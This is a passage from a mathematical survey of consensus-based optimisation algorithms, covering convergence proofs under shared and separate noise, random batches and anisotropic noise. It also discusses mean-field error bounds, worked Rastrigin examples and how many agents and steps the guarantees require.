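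Ha, Jin and Kim, in *Convergence and Error Estimates for Time-Discrete Consensus-Based Optimization Algorithms*, avoid the problem as in the noiseless case, by looking at the gaps between agents. They assume anisotropic noise and, crucially, that all agents use the same random numbers z in each round. For agents i and j, the argument runs as follows in each coordinate:

1. Agent i moves from x_i to x_i − λh(x_i − c) + σ√h (x_i − c)z.
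2. Agent j moves from x_j to x_j − λh(x_j − c) + σ√h (x_j − c)z, with the same c and the same z.
3. Subtract the second line from the first. The terms that contain c are identical and cancel, so the gap g = x_i − x_j becomes (1 − λh + σ√h z)g.
4. Square and average over z. The mean squared gap changes by exactly (1 − λh)² + σ²h.
5. Draws in different rounds are independent, so after n rounds the mean squared gap is its initial value times the n-th power of this factor.

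If B and C in the example both drew 0.2 in the first coordinate, the gap of 2 between them would shrink to 1.86 wherever c was. The conditions for agreement are the same as for a fixed c: 2λ > σ² and h < (2λ − σ²)/λ². They do not depend on f, the weights or the number of agents. The random numbers need not be normal, as long as they have mean zero and the stated variance. With two other ways of discretising the equation of motion, 2λ > σ² is enough for any h.

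Even if the gaps between agents vanish, the group could keep travelling, for instance around a loop. Ha and colleagues rule this out by adding up all of an agent's moves. The weighted average c lies among the agents, so their distances from it shrink exponentially along with the gaps, and the pulls have a finite sum. The random steps have mean zero and their variances have a finite sum, so by a standard theorem the sum of the steps also converges. With probability 1, all agents therefore approach one common point, though the argument does not show that f is low there.

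Ha, Jin and Kim (2019) had already analysed the continuous-time case in *Convergence of a First-Order Consensus-Based Global Optimization Algorithm*. In that case, the gap between any two agents follows the same exponential formula as the displacement from a fixed c, so it goes to zero with probability 1 for any σ, and typically faster when σ is larger. They need 2λ > σ² only to show that the group comes to rest at one point.

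Agents that share the same noise cannot explore independently of one another, a drawback not covered by the theorems. In each coordinate, the gaps between agents all change by the same factor, so the group can only shift and stretch or shrink along the axes. The agents therefore keep the relative arrangement they started with, however many there are.

### Separate noise and random batches

With separate noise for each agent, as in the standard update, step 3 of the argument fails. The gap becomes

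(1 − λh)g + σ√h [(x_i − c)z_i − (x_j − c)z_j],

and c no longer cancels. Two agents at the same point move apart in the next round unless that point is c. A proof has to follow the whole group at once.

*Convergence Analysis of the Discrete Consensus-Based Optimization Algorithm with Random Batch Interactions* (Ko, Ha and colleagues, 2021) does this for a more general method. In every round, the program randomly divides the N agents into batches of at most P and computes a consensus point from each batch. Agents respond only to their own batch's point. When P = N, there is a single batch and the method is the usual one.

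Ko and colleagues track the range of the group in one coordinate, the largest value minus the smallest. Without noise, each agent's new value mixes a share 1 − λh of its own value with a share λh of its batch's consensus point. If all agents are in one batch, they all mix in the same consensus point, and the range shrinks by the factor 1 − λh. Agents in different batches may have different consensus points, so the range need not shrink in a given round. But the program redraws the batches, and over enough rounds every pair of agents is likely to share a batch, so the range falls by a definite proportion on average. They then treat the noise as a disturbance of this mixing and show that the agents still converge exponentially fast to one common point if the disturbance is small enough.

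The random numbers may differ between agents and coordinates, or coincide. They must have mean zero, be independent from round to round and have a standard deviation below a threshold. The threshold depends on N, on the batch size and on λh, but not on d. For a single batch, their bound requires

σ√h < λh / (4√N).

With N = 100, λ = 1 and h = 0.1, this means σ < 0.008. Shared noise would allow any σ up to 1.38 with the same λ and h. The proof sums the worst possible effects of the noise on all agents, so the low threshold probably reflects the proof method more than the agents' behaviour.

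Their own experiments support this reading. They ran 100 agents on Rastrigin functions in 2 to 10 dimensions, with λh = 0.01 and σ√h = 0.5, which is 2,000 times the threshold for a single batch. Even for a fixed c, the mean squared distance would grow by 23 per cent a round. The typical agent still gets closer to c, because the average change in the logarithm of its distance corresponds to a factor of 0.69 a round in each coordinate. The runs used the best agent in each batch as that batch's consensus point. That agent is already at its target, so it doesn't move, and the lowest value in the group never rises. A run counted as a success if the best agent finished within 0.25 of the global minimiser in every coordinate. The table gives the success rates, each over 1,000 runs.

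| Dimensions | One batch of 100 | Batches of 50 | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.798 | 0.920 | 0.988 |
| 6 | 0.513 | 0.655 | 0.880 |
| 8 | 0.264 | 0.389 | 0.832 |
| 10 | 0.117 | 0.274 | 0.886 |

Small batches give the agents several targets at once and change them every round, so the agents keep moving around the search space for longer. They also take more rounds to settle, and each round takes about the same amount of computation. The comparison did not hold the total number of evaluations equal, so part of the advantage of small batches may come from evaluating f more often.

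### Noise with a bounded total variance

In some problems the unknown is a function, such as the distribution of heat sources along a rod, and has no natural number of dimensions. A program can represent the function by its first d Fourier coefficients, with a larger d giving a finer representation. Under isotropic noise with λ fixed, the condition 2λ > dσ² requires a smaller σ as d grows. With infinitely many coefficients, any fixed σ > 0 gives the noise infinite total variance.

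*Convergence of Time-Discrete Finite-Particle Consensus-Based Optimization in Hilbert Spaces* (Herty, Huang and Kouhkouh, 2026) lets the noise differ between directions. Its size is still proportional to the full distance |x − c|, but each direction k has its own variance β_k, and the sum S of these variances stays bounded as d grows. With β_k = 1/k², for example, S never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

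All agents again share the random numbers. Subtracting the moves of two agents leaves

(1 − λh)(x_i − x_j) + σ√h (|x_i − c| − |x_j − c|) Z,

where Z is the shared random vector, whose squared length averages S. This time c does not cancel. However, the difference between two agents' distances from c can never exceed the distance between the agents themselves. The mean squared gap therefore changes by a factor of at most

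(1 − λh)² + Sσ²h,

and the agents agree at a common point if 2λ > Sσ² and h < (2λ − Sσ²)/λ². With λ = 1, σ = 0.5, h = 0.1 and β_k = 1/k², the factor is at most 0.851, however many coefficients the program uses. Setting every β_k to 1 makes S equal to d. This recovers the condition for isotropic noise, now for finitely many agents and a moving c, but still with shared noise.

In one test, the agents searched for the source term in a one-dimensional Poisson equation whose solution should resemble a step function. The test used 20,000 agents, 500 rounds, λ = 1, σ = 0.1 and h = 0.01, with between 50 and 175 coefficients. With β_k = 1/k², the objective fell in much the same way for every number of coefficients, and the number of rounds needed to approach its final level stayed nearly constant. With isotropic noise, the objective did not fall meaningfully for any number of coefficients tested.

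Herty and colleagues attribute the failure to the total variance, which grows with d and scatters the agents. Their parameters do not support this. At σ = 0.1, dσ² is 0.5 for 50 coefficients and 1.75 for 175, both below 2λ = 2. With 50 coefficients and shared noise, the mean squared gap shrinks by at least 1.5 per cent a round under their own bound, or nearly 2,000-fold over the run, so the agents should have gathered, but in the wrong place. A more likely explanation is that noise with β_k = 1/k² puts more than 60 per cent of its variance into the first coefficient and little into the high ones, and the solution of this problem also has small high coefficients. The experiment would then be evidence for matching the noise to the problem, and weaker evidence for bounding its total variance.

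### Objectives that split into parts

Anisotropic noise can also match the structure of a problem. Suppose f is a sum of functions, each of which depends on its own block of coordinates. The standard Rastrigin function is an extreme case, with one coordinate in each block. Bonandin, Riedl and Veneruso (2026) prove in *Exploiting Structure with Anisotropic Consensus-Based Optimization* that the method takes advantage of the split for such functions without needing the blocks as input.

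When f is a sum of terms that each depend on a separate block of coordinates, the exponential weight e^(−αf) is a product of one factor per block. If the blocks are also independent in the agents' distribution, the factors for the other blocks cancel when c is computed for a given block. Anisotropic noise preserves this independence because the noise in each coordinate depends only on the displacement in that coordinate. In the mean-field limit, each block therefore evolves as a separate, smaller optimisation. Isotropic noise couples the blocks because its size in every coordinate depends on |x − c|, which includes all the coordinates.

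Let m be the number of coordinates in the largest block. In a simplified setting where f grows at least quadratically around its minimiser, Bonandin and colleagues find that the required α grows like m² log m and does not depend on d. Without the block structure, it grows with d. This greatly affects the amount of computation, because the number of agents in their guarantee depends exponentially on α. They assume 2λ > σ², a starting distribution with independent blocks, and agents that each have their own noise.

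With finitely many agents, the separation is only approximate, because an agent's weight is still the product of its factors. An agent in an excellent position in one block has little weight if it is badly placed in another.

Their experiments vary the blocks by rotating the Rastrigin function. A rotation that mixes only the coordinates within a block keeps the blocks separate. In four dimensions they used λ = 1, σ² = 1.6 and h = 0.001, ran each setting 100 times, and counted a run as a success if f(c) came within 0.25 of the minimum. Without rotation, success rates were high over a wide range of α and N. The rates dropped noticeably when the largest block had two coordinates, dropped further with three, and were lowest when the rotation mixed all four. In eight dimensions, success rates also fell as the largest block grew to seven coordinates.

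Another test doubled the ripple's height in one coordinate, which formed a block by itself, while the other three coordinates formed a harder block. The success rates looked the same as before, which is consistent with the theory that the hardest block sets the required α.

With isotropic noise, rotation made no visible difference in either dimension. Isotropic noise has no preferred axes, so rotating f together with the starting positions just rotates the run. The rotated tests differed from the unrotated ones only in where the starting cloud lay relative to the ripples. Anisotropic noise did better than isotropic noise on the unrotated function in four dimensions after both were tuned.

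The parameters limit what one can conclude from these comparisons. In four dimensions, the isotropic runs used half the σ of the anisotropic runs, which makes the mean-square factors equal. The typical rates still differ, because with c fixed the logarithm of the squared distance drifts at −1.2 under isotropic noise and at −3.6 per coordinate under anisotropic noise. Some of the difference in success may come from isotropic runs that had not finished contracting.

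In eight dimensions the anisotropic runs had σ = 3, so σ² = 9 and the condition 2λ > σ² fails by a wide margin. Typical agents still contract, at a rate of −11, but the theorem does not cover these runs. The isotropic runs had σ = 1.5, for which the typical rate is +11.5, so agents would tend to move away from a fixed c. Under such settings, identical success rates with and without rotation are weak evidence about the method.

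The benefit depends on the blocks lining up with the coordinate axes. A user who knows how the variables group together can choose coordinates that keep the groups apart. Bonandin and colleagues suggest, as future work, an algorithm that would learn suitable noise directions during the run.

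## When the point agreed on is the global minimiser

Agents that have gathered at any one point stay there, and the same holds in the mean-field limit. Huang and Kouhkouh (2024), in *Self-interacting CBO*, note that every single-point distribution is therefore a resting state, which makes the method's long-run behaviour hard to study. For many random processes, mathematicians can show that there is only one resting distribution and that the process approaches it from every start. Consensus-based optimisation has one for every point in space, and Fornasier and colleagues describe each as a potential attractor. A correctness proof therefore has to follow the agents from their start and show that they end at x*.

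### Two agents on a line

The simplest case has one dimension, two agents and no noise. *One Dimensional Consensus Based Algorithm for Non-Convex Optimization* (Choi and Koo, 2021) analyses it in continuous time. The agents are at x₁ and x₂, with x₁ on the left, and the gap g between them shrinks like e^(−λt). Agent 1 moves right at speed λw₂g, and agent 2 moves left at speed λw₁g. When α is large, the agent with the higher value of f therefore does nearly all the moving, even if it has to climb a hump in f.

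Suppose that x* lies between the two starting points. The agents close the gap completely, so either they meet exactly at x* or one of them reaches x* and moves on. Say that agent 1 reaches x* when the gap is g₀. It now has the lowest possible value, but agent 2 still has a little weight and keeps pulling it to the right. The final error is the distance that agent 1 still travels. Since the gap shrinks at the rate λg, this distance equals

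∫ w₂ dg, taken from g = 0 to g = g₀.

If f rises with slope 1 to the right of x*, agent 2's value is higher by g, so w₂ = 1/(1 + e^(αg)). The integral is then just under 0.69/α, or 0.007 at α = 100. Around a smooth minimum the error is larger, because f is nearly flat there and agents close to x* have almost the same value. For f(x) = x² and a distant agent 2, solving the equation numerically gives an error of about 0.48/√α, or 0.048 at α = 100. Choi and Koo's bound for this case is 0.059. They prove that, however many local minimisers f has, the error is at most a constant divided by √α for all sufficiently large α, whenever f is twice differentiable with a positive second derivative at x*.

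More agents can make the result worse. If one agent is at x* and the other N − 1 are together at a distant point on the slope, the weights of the distant agents add up and the error becomes almost log(N)/α, which is 0.69/α for two agents and 4.6/α for a hundred. Choi and Koo conclude that two agents are enough in one dimension.

That conclusion does not hold in higher dimensions, because two agents without noise never leave the line that joins them, and x* will almost never lie on that line. Even in one dimension, it depends on continuous time. With λh = 0.1 and a gap of 8, the moving agent jumps by 0.8 in one round and can miss a narrow valley.

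### The first proof: shrinking the spread

Carrillo and colleagues treated the mean-field limit in any number of dimensions, with noise. They first showed that the agents agree and then that they agree near x*. Write V for the spread, the average of |x − m|², where m is the plain mean. The pull shrinks V at the rate 2λ. The noise adds dσ² times the average of |x − c|², which equals V + |m − c|². Together,

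dV/dt = −(2λ − dσ²)V + dσ²|m − c|².

If c were equal to m, the spread would shrink exponentially whenever 2λ > dσ². But the weights exist precisely to move c away from m, and for large α the distance |m − c| can be much larger than the spread alone would suggest. To control it, Carrillo and colleagues use the agents' average weight relative to an agent at x*:

M = average of e^(−α(f(x) − f(x*))).

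M lies between 0 and 1, and it is close to 1 only if nearly all agents have values within about 1/α of the minimum. The average of |x − c|² is at most V/M, so

dV/dt ≤ −(2λ − dσ²/M)V.

The spread is certain to shrink while M exceeds dσ²/(2λ), which is 0.125 for d = 1, λ = 1 and σ = 0.5. The four agents used earlier, at 0.1, 1, 2 and −1.5 on the Rastrigin function, have M = 0.25 at α = 1 but only 0.002 at α = 10.

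M also changes as the agents move. Carrillo and colleagues assume that f is twice differentiable with bounded second derivatives, and show that M² then falls no faster than at a rate proportional to V. If V starts small enough and shrinks exponentially, the total loss is small enough that M never drops below half its starting value M₀, which keeps V shrinking. The mean m moves more and more slowly, and the agents converge to some point p.

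Correctness now follows from M itself. Once all agents are at p, M equals e^(−α(f(p) − f(x*))). Since M is still at least M₀/2,

f(p) − f(x*) ≤ (1/α) log(2/M₀).

By the Laplace principle, the right-hand side goes to zero as α grows, provided that the support of the starting distribution contains x*. A large enough α therefore brings p as close to x* as one likes.

### Why the first proof needs a start near the answer

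The accuracy in the second step requires a large α, but the first step restricts the start more severely as α grows. Without noise, which is the most favourable case, the conditions amount to

V₀ ≤ 3M₀² / (4αC),

where V₀ is the starting spread and C is the bound on the second derivatives of f. A larger α shrinks the right-hand side directly. It also shrinks M₀ unless the agents already sit where f is close to its minimum. Fornasier and colleagues pointed this out in 2021 and concluded that one could hardly design such a start without a good initial guess for x*.

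On the Rastrigin example, C is about 101. A group spread evenly from −1 to 7 meets the condition only for α below about 0.0013, and at such values c is practically the plain mean. If the agents instead start from a normal distribution centred exactly at x*, its standard deviation can be at most about 0.07/√α, or 0.007 at α = 100. With that standard deviation, the bound on f(p) places the agreed point within about 0.013 of x*, which is farther than the typical agent's starting distance.

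Carrillo and colleagues remark that λ and σ can be chosen independently of α, but their condition contains the average weight of the starting agents, which depends on α. For a fixed start, the condition therefore eventually fails as α grows. Raising λ does not help either. Without noise, a larger λ only makes the agents follow the same paths faster.

The restriction also appears outside the mean-field limit. The time-discrete proofs with shared noise show that the agents agree under mild conditions, but according to Fornasier and colleagues, these proofs need a similarly concentrated start to show that the agreed value is close to the minimum.

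### The second proof: shrinking the distance to the minimiser

Fornasier and colleagues replaced the spread with the error E, the average of |x − x*|². If E goes to zero, the agents agree on x*. Using E also removes the troublesome comparison between c and m. The proof must instead show that c stays close to x*, which is easier with a larger α.

Let D be the distance |c − x*|. The equation for E takes three steps:

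1. The pull changes an agent's squared distance from x* at the rate −2λ(x − x*)·(x − c), where the dot is the inner product of two vectors.
2. The noise raises it at the average rate dσ²|x − c|².
3. Replace x − c with (x − x*) − (c − x*) in both terms, and average over all agents.

The result is

dE/dt = −(2λ − dσ²)E + 2(λ − dσ²)(m − x*)·(c − x*) + dσ²D².

Since |m − x*| is at most √E, this gives the inequality in their paper:

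dE/dt ≤ −(2λ − dσ²)E + 2(λ + dσ²)√E·D + dσ²D².

So far x* could be any fixed point, as they remark. The agents will approach whatever point c stays close to, and f matters only through D.

If D is a small enough fraction of √E, the last two terms cancel at most a fraction θ of the decay, where θ is a chosen number between 0 and 1. E then shrinks at a rate of at least (1 − θ)(2λ − dσ²). With d = 1, λ = 1, σ = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, this rate is 0.875, and it is enough that D ≤ 0.175√E, which means that c is at least about six times closer to x* than a typical agent is.

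The Laplace bound in the section on weights makes D as small as one likes for large α, provided that some share of the agents stays in each small ball around x*. The share may be tiny, but it must not fall to zero during the run. This requires noise, because otherwise the pull toward c can carry every agent out of the ball in finite time. Fornasier and colleagues show that, with noise, the share shrinks at most exponentially, like e^(−qt).

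Their value of q is very large. For a ball of radius 0.1 and a consensus point that stays within 0.5 of x*, with the same λ and σ, it is about 1,400. A rough calculation shows why noise matters and how pessimistic this is. Inside a small ball, the pull and the noise of an agent at distance B from c are nearly constant, and in one dimension the share of agents that have never left a ball of radius r then decays at the rate

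π²σ²B²/(8r²) + λ²/(2σ²).

For r = 0.1 and B = 0.5 this is about 10. The second term grows without limit as σ goes to zero. Fornasier and colleagues call their estimate pessimistic and observe that in successful runs the share near x* usually rises from the start. The proof still works with a poor estimate because the α required depends on the share only through its logarithm.

The last step is to consider the first moment when either E has fallen to the chosen accuracy ε or D has become too large a fraction of √E. Until then E has only decreased, so c has stayed within a known distance of x*, and the share in the ball has a known lower bound. If α is large enough, the Laplace bound then keeps D below the allowed fraction of √E at that moment. So E must reach ε before D can become too large.

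### What the theorem requires and what it gives

The theorem fixes the starting distribution, the accuracy ε and θ, in that order. It then guarantees a threshold α₀ such that for every larger α the error obeys

E(t) ≤ E(0) · e^(−(1 − θ)(2λ − dσ²)t)

until it reaches ε. This happens no later than

T = log(E(0)/ε) / ((1 − θ)(2λ − dσ²)).

For agents spread evenly from −1 to 7, E(0) is 14.3. Reaching ε = 0.01 with the parameters above takes at most 8.3 units of time, or about 830 rounds with h = 0.01.

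The table lists the main assumptions and what each one does.

| Assumption | Purpose in the proof | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Near x*, the distance from x* is at most (f(x) − f(x*))^ν/η | A low value implies a nearby position | The agents may settle anywhere on a flat valley floor |
| Farther away, f exceeds f(x*) by a fixed margin | No distant point competes with x* | Distant agents with almost equal values keep c away from x* |
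| Every ball around x* contains a positive share of the starting agents | A large α can bring c close to x* | The Laplace bound is infinite |
| σ > 0 | Some agents remain near x* throughout | The pull can empty the neighbourhood of x* |
| 2λ > dσ² | E shrinks once c is close to x* | The noise outweighs the pull |

The first two assumptions imply that x* is the only global minimiser. They allow any number of local minimisers, and f must be continuous but need not be differentiable. The theorem also assumes that the mean-field equation has a solution. The existence results that Fornasier and colleagues cite require that f grows no faster than a quadratic, and that it is either bounded or grows at least quadratically far from the origin.

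The assumption on the starting distribution is much weaker than in the first proof. *ProxiCBO* (2026), which proves a similar theorem for a variant of the method, stresses that this distribution need not be concentrated around the minimiser. It only has to give every neighbourhood of x* positive probability.

The threshold α₀ can be very large. When E has fallen to 0.01, the condition above requires c to be within 0.0175 of x*. For the evenly spread group in the Rastrigin example, the Laplace bound guarantees this only for α above roughly 120,000, even if the share of agents near x* never drops below its starting value.

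As ε goes to zero, c must approach x* and α₀ grows without limit, so no single α works for every accuracy. For a fixed α, the theorem does not cover what happens after E reaches ε, and the agents may then agree on a point slightly away from x*.

Some later results cover unlimited time by changing the method. *Uniform-in-time mean-field limit estimate for the Consensus-Based Optimization* (2024) studies a version rescaled by a factor κ < 1, in which a group gathered at one point stays there only if that point is the origin. With a further parameter δ > 0, the group does not stay at the origin either. *Faithful global convergence for the rescaled Consensus-Based Optimization* (2025) proves that a rescaled method of this kind has exactly one resting distribution, which the agents approach exponentially fast. *Consensus-Based Optimization Beyond Finite-Time Analysis* (2025) bounds the error of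 another variant at arbitrarily late times and finds that the agents end up within a distance of order 1/√α of x*, the same order as for Choi and Koo's two agents. That theorem requires f to be three times differentiable and to grow at least quadratically everywhere, and assumes a normal starting distribution.

### What "convexification" means

Averaged over its own noise, an agent's position x̄ in the mean-field limit obeys

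dx̄/dt = −λ(x̄ − c).

If c is close to x*, the agent moves on average in a straight line to x*, and its remaining distance shrinks like e^(−λt). Gradient descent on the function |x − x*|² would produce the same path. That function is convex and has a single minimum, however many local minima f has. This is why Fornasier and colleagues describe the method, in the limit of infinitely many agents, as a convexification of a very large class of problems.

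The description is accurate for the average motion, but it assumes that c is already close to x*. An extreme example shows how much that assumption leaves out. In ten dimensions, let f equal 1 everywhere except in a hole, a cube of side 0.002 around x*, where it falls steadily to 0. If the agents start evenly spread over a cube of side 8, about one in 10³⁶ starts in the hole. An infinite group still has agents there, and at α = 120 they hold about 99 per cent of the total weight. The consensus point is therefore close to x* from the start, and every agent heads straight for it. In a group of a billion, almost certainly no agent would start in the hole, and f would equal 1 at every agent's position.

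The function in this example satisfies the theorem's growth conditions. Fornasier and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of a problem must lie in how well a finite group of agents approximates the infinite one. Bonandin and colleagues combine a mean-field theorem with an estimate of that approximation to get a guarantee for the algorithm itself.

### Two experiments

Fornasier and colleagues illustrated the straight paths on a two-dimensional Rastrigin function. They ran the method 100 times with 32,000 agents, drawn from a normal distribution centred at (8, 8) with variance 20 in each coordinate. The parameters were λ = 1, σ = 0.1, h = 0.01 and α = 10¹⁵. They added three agents to every run, starting at (−2, 4), (−1.5, −1.5) and (4.5, 1.5). The average path of each of these three agents over the 100 runs was a straight line to the global minimiser, across the ridges and valleys in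 between. Individual paths scattered around the average, but less so when there were more agents.

The three agents would also have moved in straight lines if c had settled at a local minimiser, so straight paths alone do not show that the method found x*. The experiment shows that c was close to x* almost from the beginning, which was likely with so many agents. About ten of the 32,000 would have started in the unit square around x*, even though the group was centred more than 11 units away.

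The second experiment is the 320,000-agent one from the first section, in which the spread could rise while the error fell. With σ = 0.5 and a starting variance of 0.8, the error fell at the rate 2λ − dσ² = 1.75 from all four starting means, 1 to 4, as the theorem predicts for large α.

According to the equation for V, the spread grows whenever dσ²|m − c|² exceeds (2λ − dσ²)V. With these parameters and c near 0, this happens when the mean is more than 2.4 away from x*, so the spread should rise for the starts at 3 and 4 but not for those at 1 and 2. If the start is at 4 and c is exactly at 0, the equations predict that the spread climbs from 0.8 to about 1.16 by time 0.34, while the error falls from 16.8 to 9.3. The spread rises temporarily because agents far from c make large random steps as the group travels. A proof that requires the spread to shrink from the beginning cannot cover such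 a run, even though the run succeeds.

The result of this experiment also depended on the number of agents. For the start at 4, only about two of the 320,000 agents would begin close enough to 0 to have a lower value than the bottom of the next valley, and with 1,000 agents there would usually be none.

### When no agent starts near the minimiser

The theorem requires a positive share of the starting agents in every ball around x*, which a user cannot check without knowing where x* is. In 2021, Fornasier and colleagues argued that this requirement was not restrictive, because the noise would immediately spread the distribution everywhere. The argument is plausible but incomplete, since standard results about spreading require noise everywhere and the noise here vanishes at c.

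In *Regularity and positivity of solutions of the Consensus-Based Optimization equation* (2025), Fornasier and Sun proved that the distribution of agents has full support at every later time, meaning that every ball in space contains a positive share of the agents. Their proof covers two or more dimensions and starting distributions with a smooth density. Sun extended the result to one dimension and to almost any starting distribution in *Regularization and Full Support for the CBO Equation with Measure Initial Data* (2026). The agents can even start at a few isolated points, as long as they don't all start at the same point and the distribution doesn't have very heavy tails.

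The noise is positive away from c, so a density that is positive at one point soon becomes positive at every point the agents can reach without crossing c. In two or more dimensions, the agents can always go around c. In one dimension, c splits the line in two, and in continuous time no agent can cross a fixed c. But c is a weighted average of the agents' positions with positive weights, so the agents cannot all be on one side of it. Both sides therefore contain agents, and the density spreads through each side separately.

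Sun uses this to remove the assumption on the start from the convergence theorem:

1. Run the method for any positive length of time with some fixed α.
2. Take the resulting distribution, which now has full support, as a new start.
3. Choose the desired accuracy, and then an α large enough for this new start.
4. Run the method again.

The order matters because the required α depends on the share of agents near x*, which the first run determines. The result covers fewer objectives than the original theorem because it requires f to be twice differentiable and e^(−αf) to fall off faster than any power of the distance from the origin. The second condition excludes bounded functions such as the one with the small hole.

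Full support guarantees only that the share is positive. Suppose x* = 0, all agents start between 4 and 6, and c stays at 5. With λ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the share of agents at or below 0 never exceeds about 4 in 100 million. In an infinite group, a larger α can make up for this small share, but a group of a few thousand will almost certainly have no agent at or below 0.

In their 2026 paper, Fornasier and colleagues show a similar run in one dimension, in which the agents gather at x = 5 although the global minimiser is at 0, outside the starting distribution. They describe this as untypical of higher dimensions, where the minimiser always lies in the support of the evolving distribution. But Sun's theorem establishes full support in one dimension too, so a lack of support cannot explain the failure. More likely, too few agents ever come near 0, which can happen in any number of dimensions.

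## How many agents and how many steps a guarantee requires

The mean-field convergence theorem describes infinitely many agents that move in continuous time. A program moves N agents in steps of length h, and both differences add to the error.

### Three sources of error

We can compare a real run with the limit by pairing each agent with its idealised counterpart from the first section, here called its twin. The twin has the same starting point and noise but moves in continuous time as part of the infinite group. An agent's distance from x* is at most its distance from its twin plus the twin's distance from x*. The mean-field theorem bounds the twin's distance from x*. The distance between agent and twin comes from the time step and the finite number of agents.

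In their 2025 paper, Bonandin and colleagues turn this comparison into a bound for the standard update with separate noise for each agent. After a run of length T, the mean squared distance of any one agent from x* is at most

C_h · h + C_N / N + 2E(0) · e^(−(1 − θ)(2λ − dσ²)T).

E(0) is the error of the starting distribution, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the slack from the mean-field theorem. With anisotropic noise, the d in the exponent becomes 1. The constants C_h and C_N depend on f, α, λ, σ, T and the starting distribution, but not on h or N. The bound holds once α exceeds a threshold that depends on T, so the guarantee may fail if the algorithm runs for longer than planned. The bound covers the plain mean of the agents' positions, while the algorithm returns c. The two differ little once the agents have gathered.

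The rate 1/N requires the average of |x|⁶ over the starting distribution to be finite, as it is for uniform and normal distributions. The proof uses a separate bound for the rare runs in which the twins stray unusually far. If the average of |x|^q is finite, those runs have a probability of order N^(−q/4) at most and add an error of order N^(−(q−2)/4), which equals 1/N at q = 6. With q = 4, the rate drops to 1/√N.

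An earlier guarantee by Fornasier and colleagues, published in its journal version in 2024, bounds a probability instead. Up to constant factors, the mean of the agents' positions ends within squared distance ε of x* with probability at least

1 − δ − (C_h · h + C_N / N + ε_∞) / ε,

where ε_∞ is the accuracy that the infinite group reaches, and C_h and C_N are again constants independent of h and N. The number δ is an allowance for runs in which the agents stray too far for the proof to control them. More agents do not reduce it, and the constants grow exponentially in 1/δ. If C_N contained the factor e^(1/δ), lowering δ from 0.02 to 0.01 would multiply the required number of agents by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

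The mean-square theorem has no δ, but it still gives a probability bound, because the chance that the squared distance exceeds ε is at most the mean squared distance divided by ε. For example, a mean squared distance of at most 0.0005 guarantees a squared distance below 0.01 with at least 95 per cent probability.

### From a target accuracy to the parameters

Because C_h and C_N depend on α and T, the user cannot start by choosing the number of agents. Bonandin and colleagues give a recipe that allots a third of the target ε to each source of error. For a start with a finite sixth moment, it runs as follows:

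1. Fix λ, σ and θ with 2λ > dσ², and choose α large enough for the infinite group to reach the accuracy it needs.
2. Choose a run time T of at least log(6E(0)/ε) / ((1 − θ)(2λ − dσ²)) + 1.
3. Choose N of at least 3C_N/ε.
4. Choose h of at most ε/(3C_h), and run for T/h steps, rounded up.

With λ = 1, σ = 0.5, two dimensions, isotropic noise and θ = 0.1, the guaranteed rate is 0.9 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.35. At this rate, the infinite group takes a time of log(10,000)/1.35, or 6.8, to reduce the squared distance 10,000-fold, which is 683 steps at h = 0.01. The recipe gives a time of 9.15, or 915 steps. The extra factor of 6 inside its logarithm combines a factor of 3 from splitting ε three ways with a factor of 2 from the comparison with the twin, since (a + b)² can be as large as 2a² + 2b².

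Step 1 requires a larger α than the target suggests. The mean-field theorem guarantees exponential decay only until the error reaches a chosen accuracy, and it doesn't determine exactly when that happens. The chosen accuracy must therefore correspond to a small enough error that even the earliest possible time is late enough. In the example, α must be large enough for a 375,000-fold reduction in error.

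The number of steps is modest but may still be too high. If c stayed exactly at x*, the contraction factor for the discrete update would give a 10,000-fold reduction after 614 steps at h = 0.01, or 62 at h = 0.1. The term C_h · h allows for a consensus point that moves between steps. According to Bonandin and colleagues, this term usually does not dominate in practice, because the computing budget limits N. They add that the more elaborate Milstein scheme would replace h with h² in the bound.

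For fixed constants, N and the number of steps each grow like 1/ε, so f is evaluated about 9C_N C_h T/ε² times in total. Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of evaluations, apart from the effect of a slightly longer run time T.

### What the rate 1/N hides

The constant C_N in the 1/N rate depends on the difficulty of the problem. In the 2024 bound, it grows exponentially with α, λ, σ and T. For a variant confined to a bounded surface, Fornasier and colleagues cite an earlier result whose constant depends on a factor of about e^(αR), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest values of f on the surface.

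On the Rastrigin example between −1 and 7, R is 49, and the mean-field theorem guaranteed a mean squared distance of 0.01 only for α above roughly 120,000. If the factor e^(αR) applied to this run too, the guarantee would require at least e^(αR) agents, a number with about 2.5 million digits.

A plain grid needs far fewer evaluations on this problem. Since f(x) is at most 50.35x², any point within 0.014 of 0 has a value of at most 0.01. A grid of 284 evenly spaced points between −1 and 7 contains such a point, so the best grid point also has a value of at most 0.01. Because f(x) is never less than x², the squared distance of that best point from 0 is at most 0.01 as well. Even with a single agent, the consensus method would use more evaluations, since the mean-field theorem alone allows for about 830 steps.

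A grid becomes impractical as d grows. For the sum of ten such functions, the same argument requires about 3 × 10²⁹ grid points. The known guarantee for the consensus method is no better. By the informal estimate in the section on weights, α has to grow like d·log(1/ε)/ε from an evenly spread start. Substituting this into e^(αR) gives (1/ε)^(Rd/ε), ignoring constants, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for R = 1, ε = 0.1 and d = 10. These are upper bounds that combine several worst cases, so they do not show that the method needs this many agents. But so far, any advantage over a grid in high dimensions rests on experiments and on special structure in f, not on the general theorem.

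### How many agents it takes to cover the start

A simpler calculation shows where part of the difficulty lies. Suppose that agents start evenly spread over a box, and that an agent counts as near x* if it lies in a given tenth of the range in every coordinate. One agent is near with probability 0.1^d. The chance that at least one of N agents is near is 1 − (1 − 0.1^d)^N, and it reaches 99 per cent at these numbers:

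| Dimensions | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 459 |
| 5 | 460,515 |
| 10 | about 46 billion |

The method does not necessarily need this many agents, because they move and evaluate f again in every round. The overall shape of f may also move them towards x* from far away. On the Rastrigin function, the underlying parabola generally gives more weight to agents closer to x*, which draws the group inward before any agent has found the right valley. In Ko and colleagues' experiments in ten dimensions, 100 agents with small batches succeeded in 89 per cent of runs.

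The number needed may also be higher than these figures. An agent in the right tenth of every range may be on top of a ripple and have a higher objective value than an agent in a distant valley, and then it has little influence on c.

Coverage matters most when f gives no guidance outside a small region, like the flat function with a small hole in the previous section. Agents can find that hole only by luck. Even then, the number of evaluations matters rather than the number of agents. If the positions in different rounds were independent and evenly spread, 46 billion evaluations would take 67 million agents over 683 rounds. In a real run the agents draw together, so later rounds explore less and less of the box.

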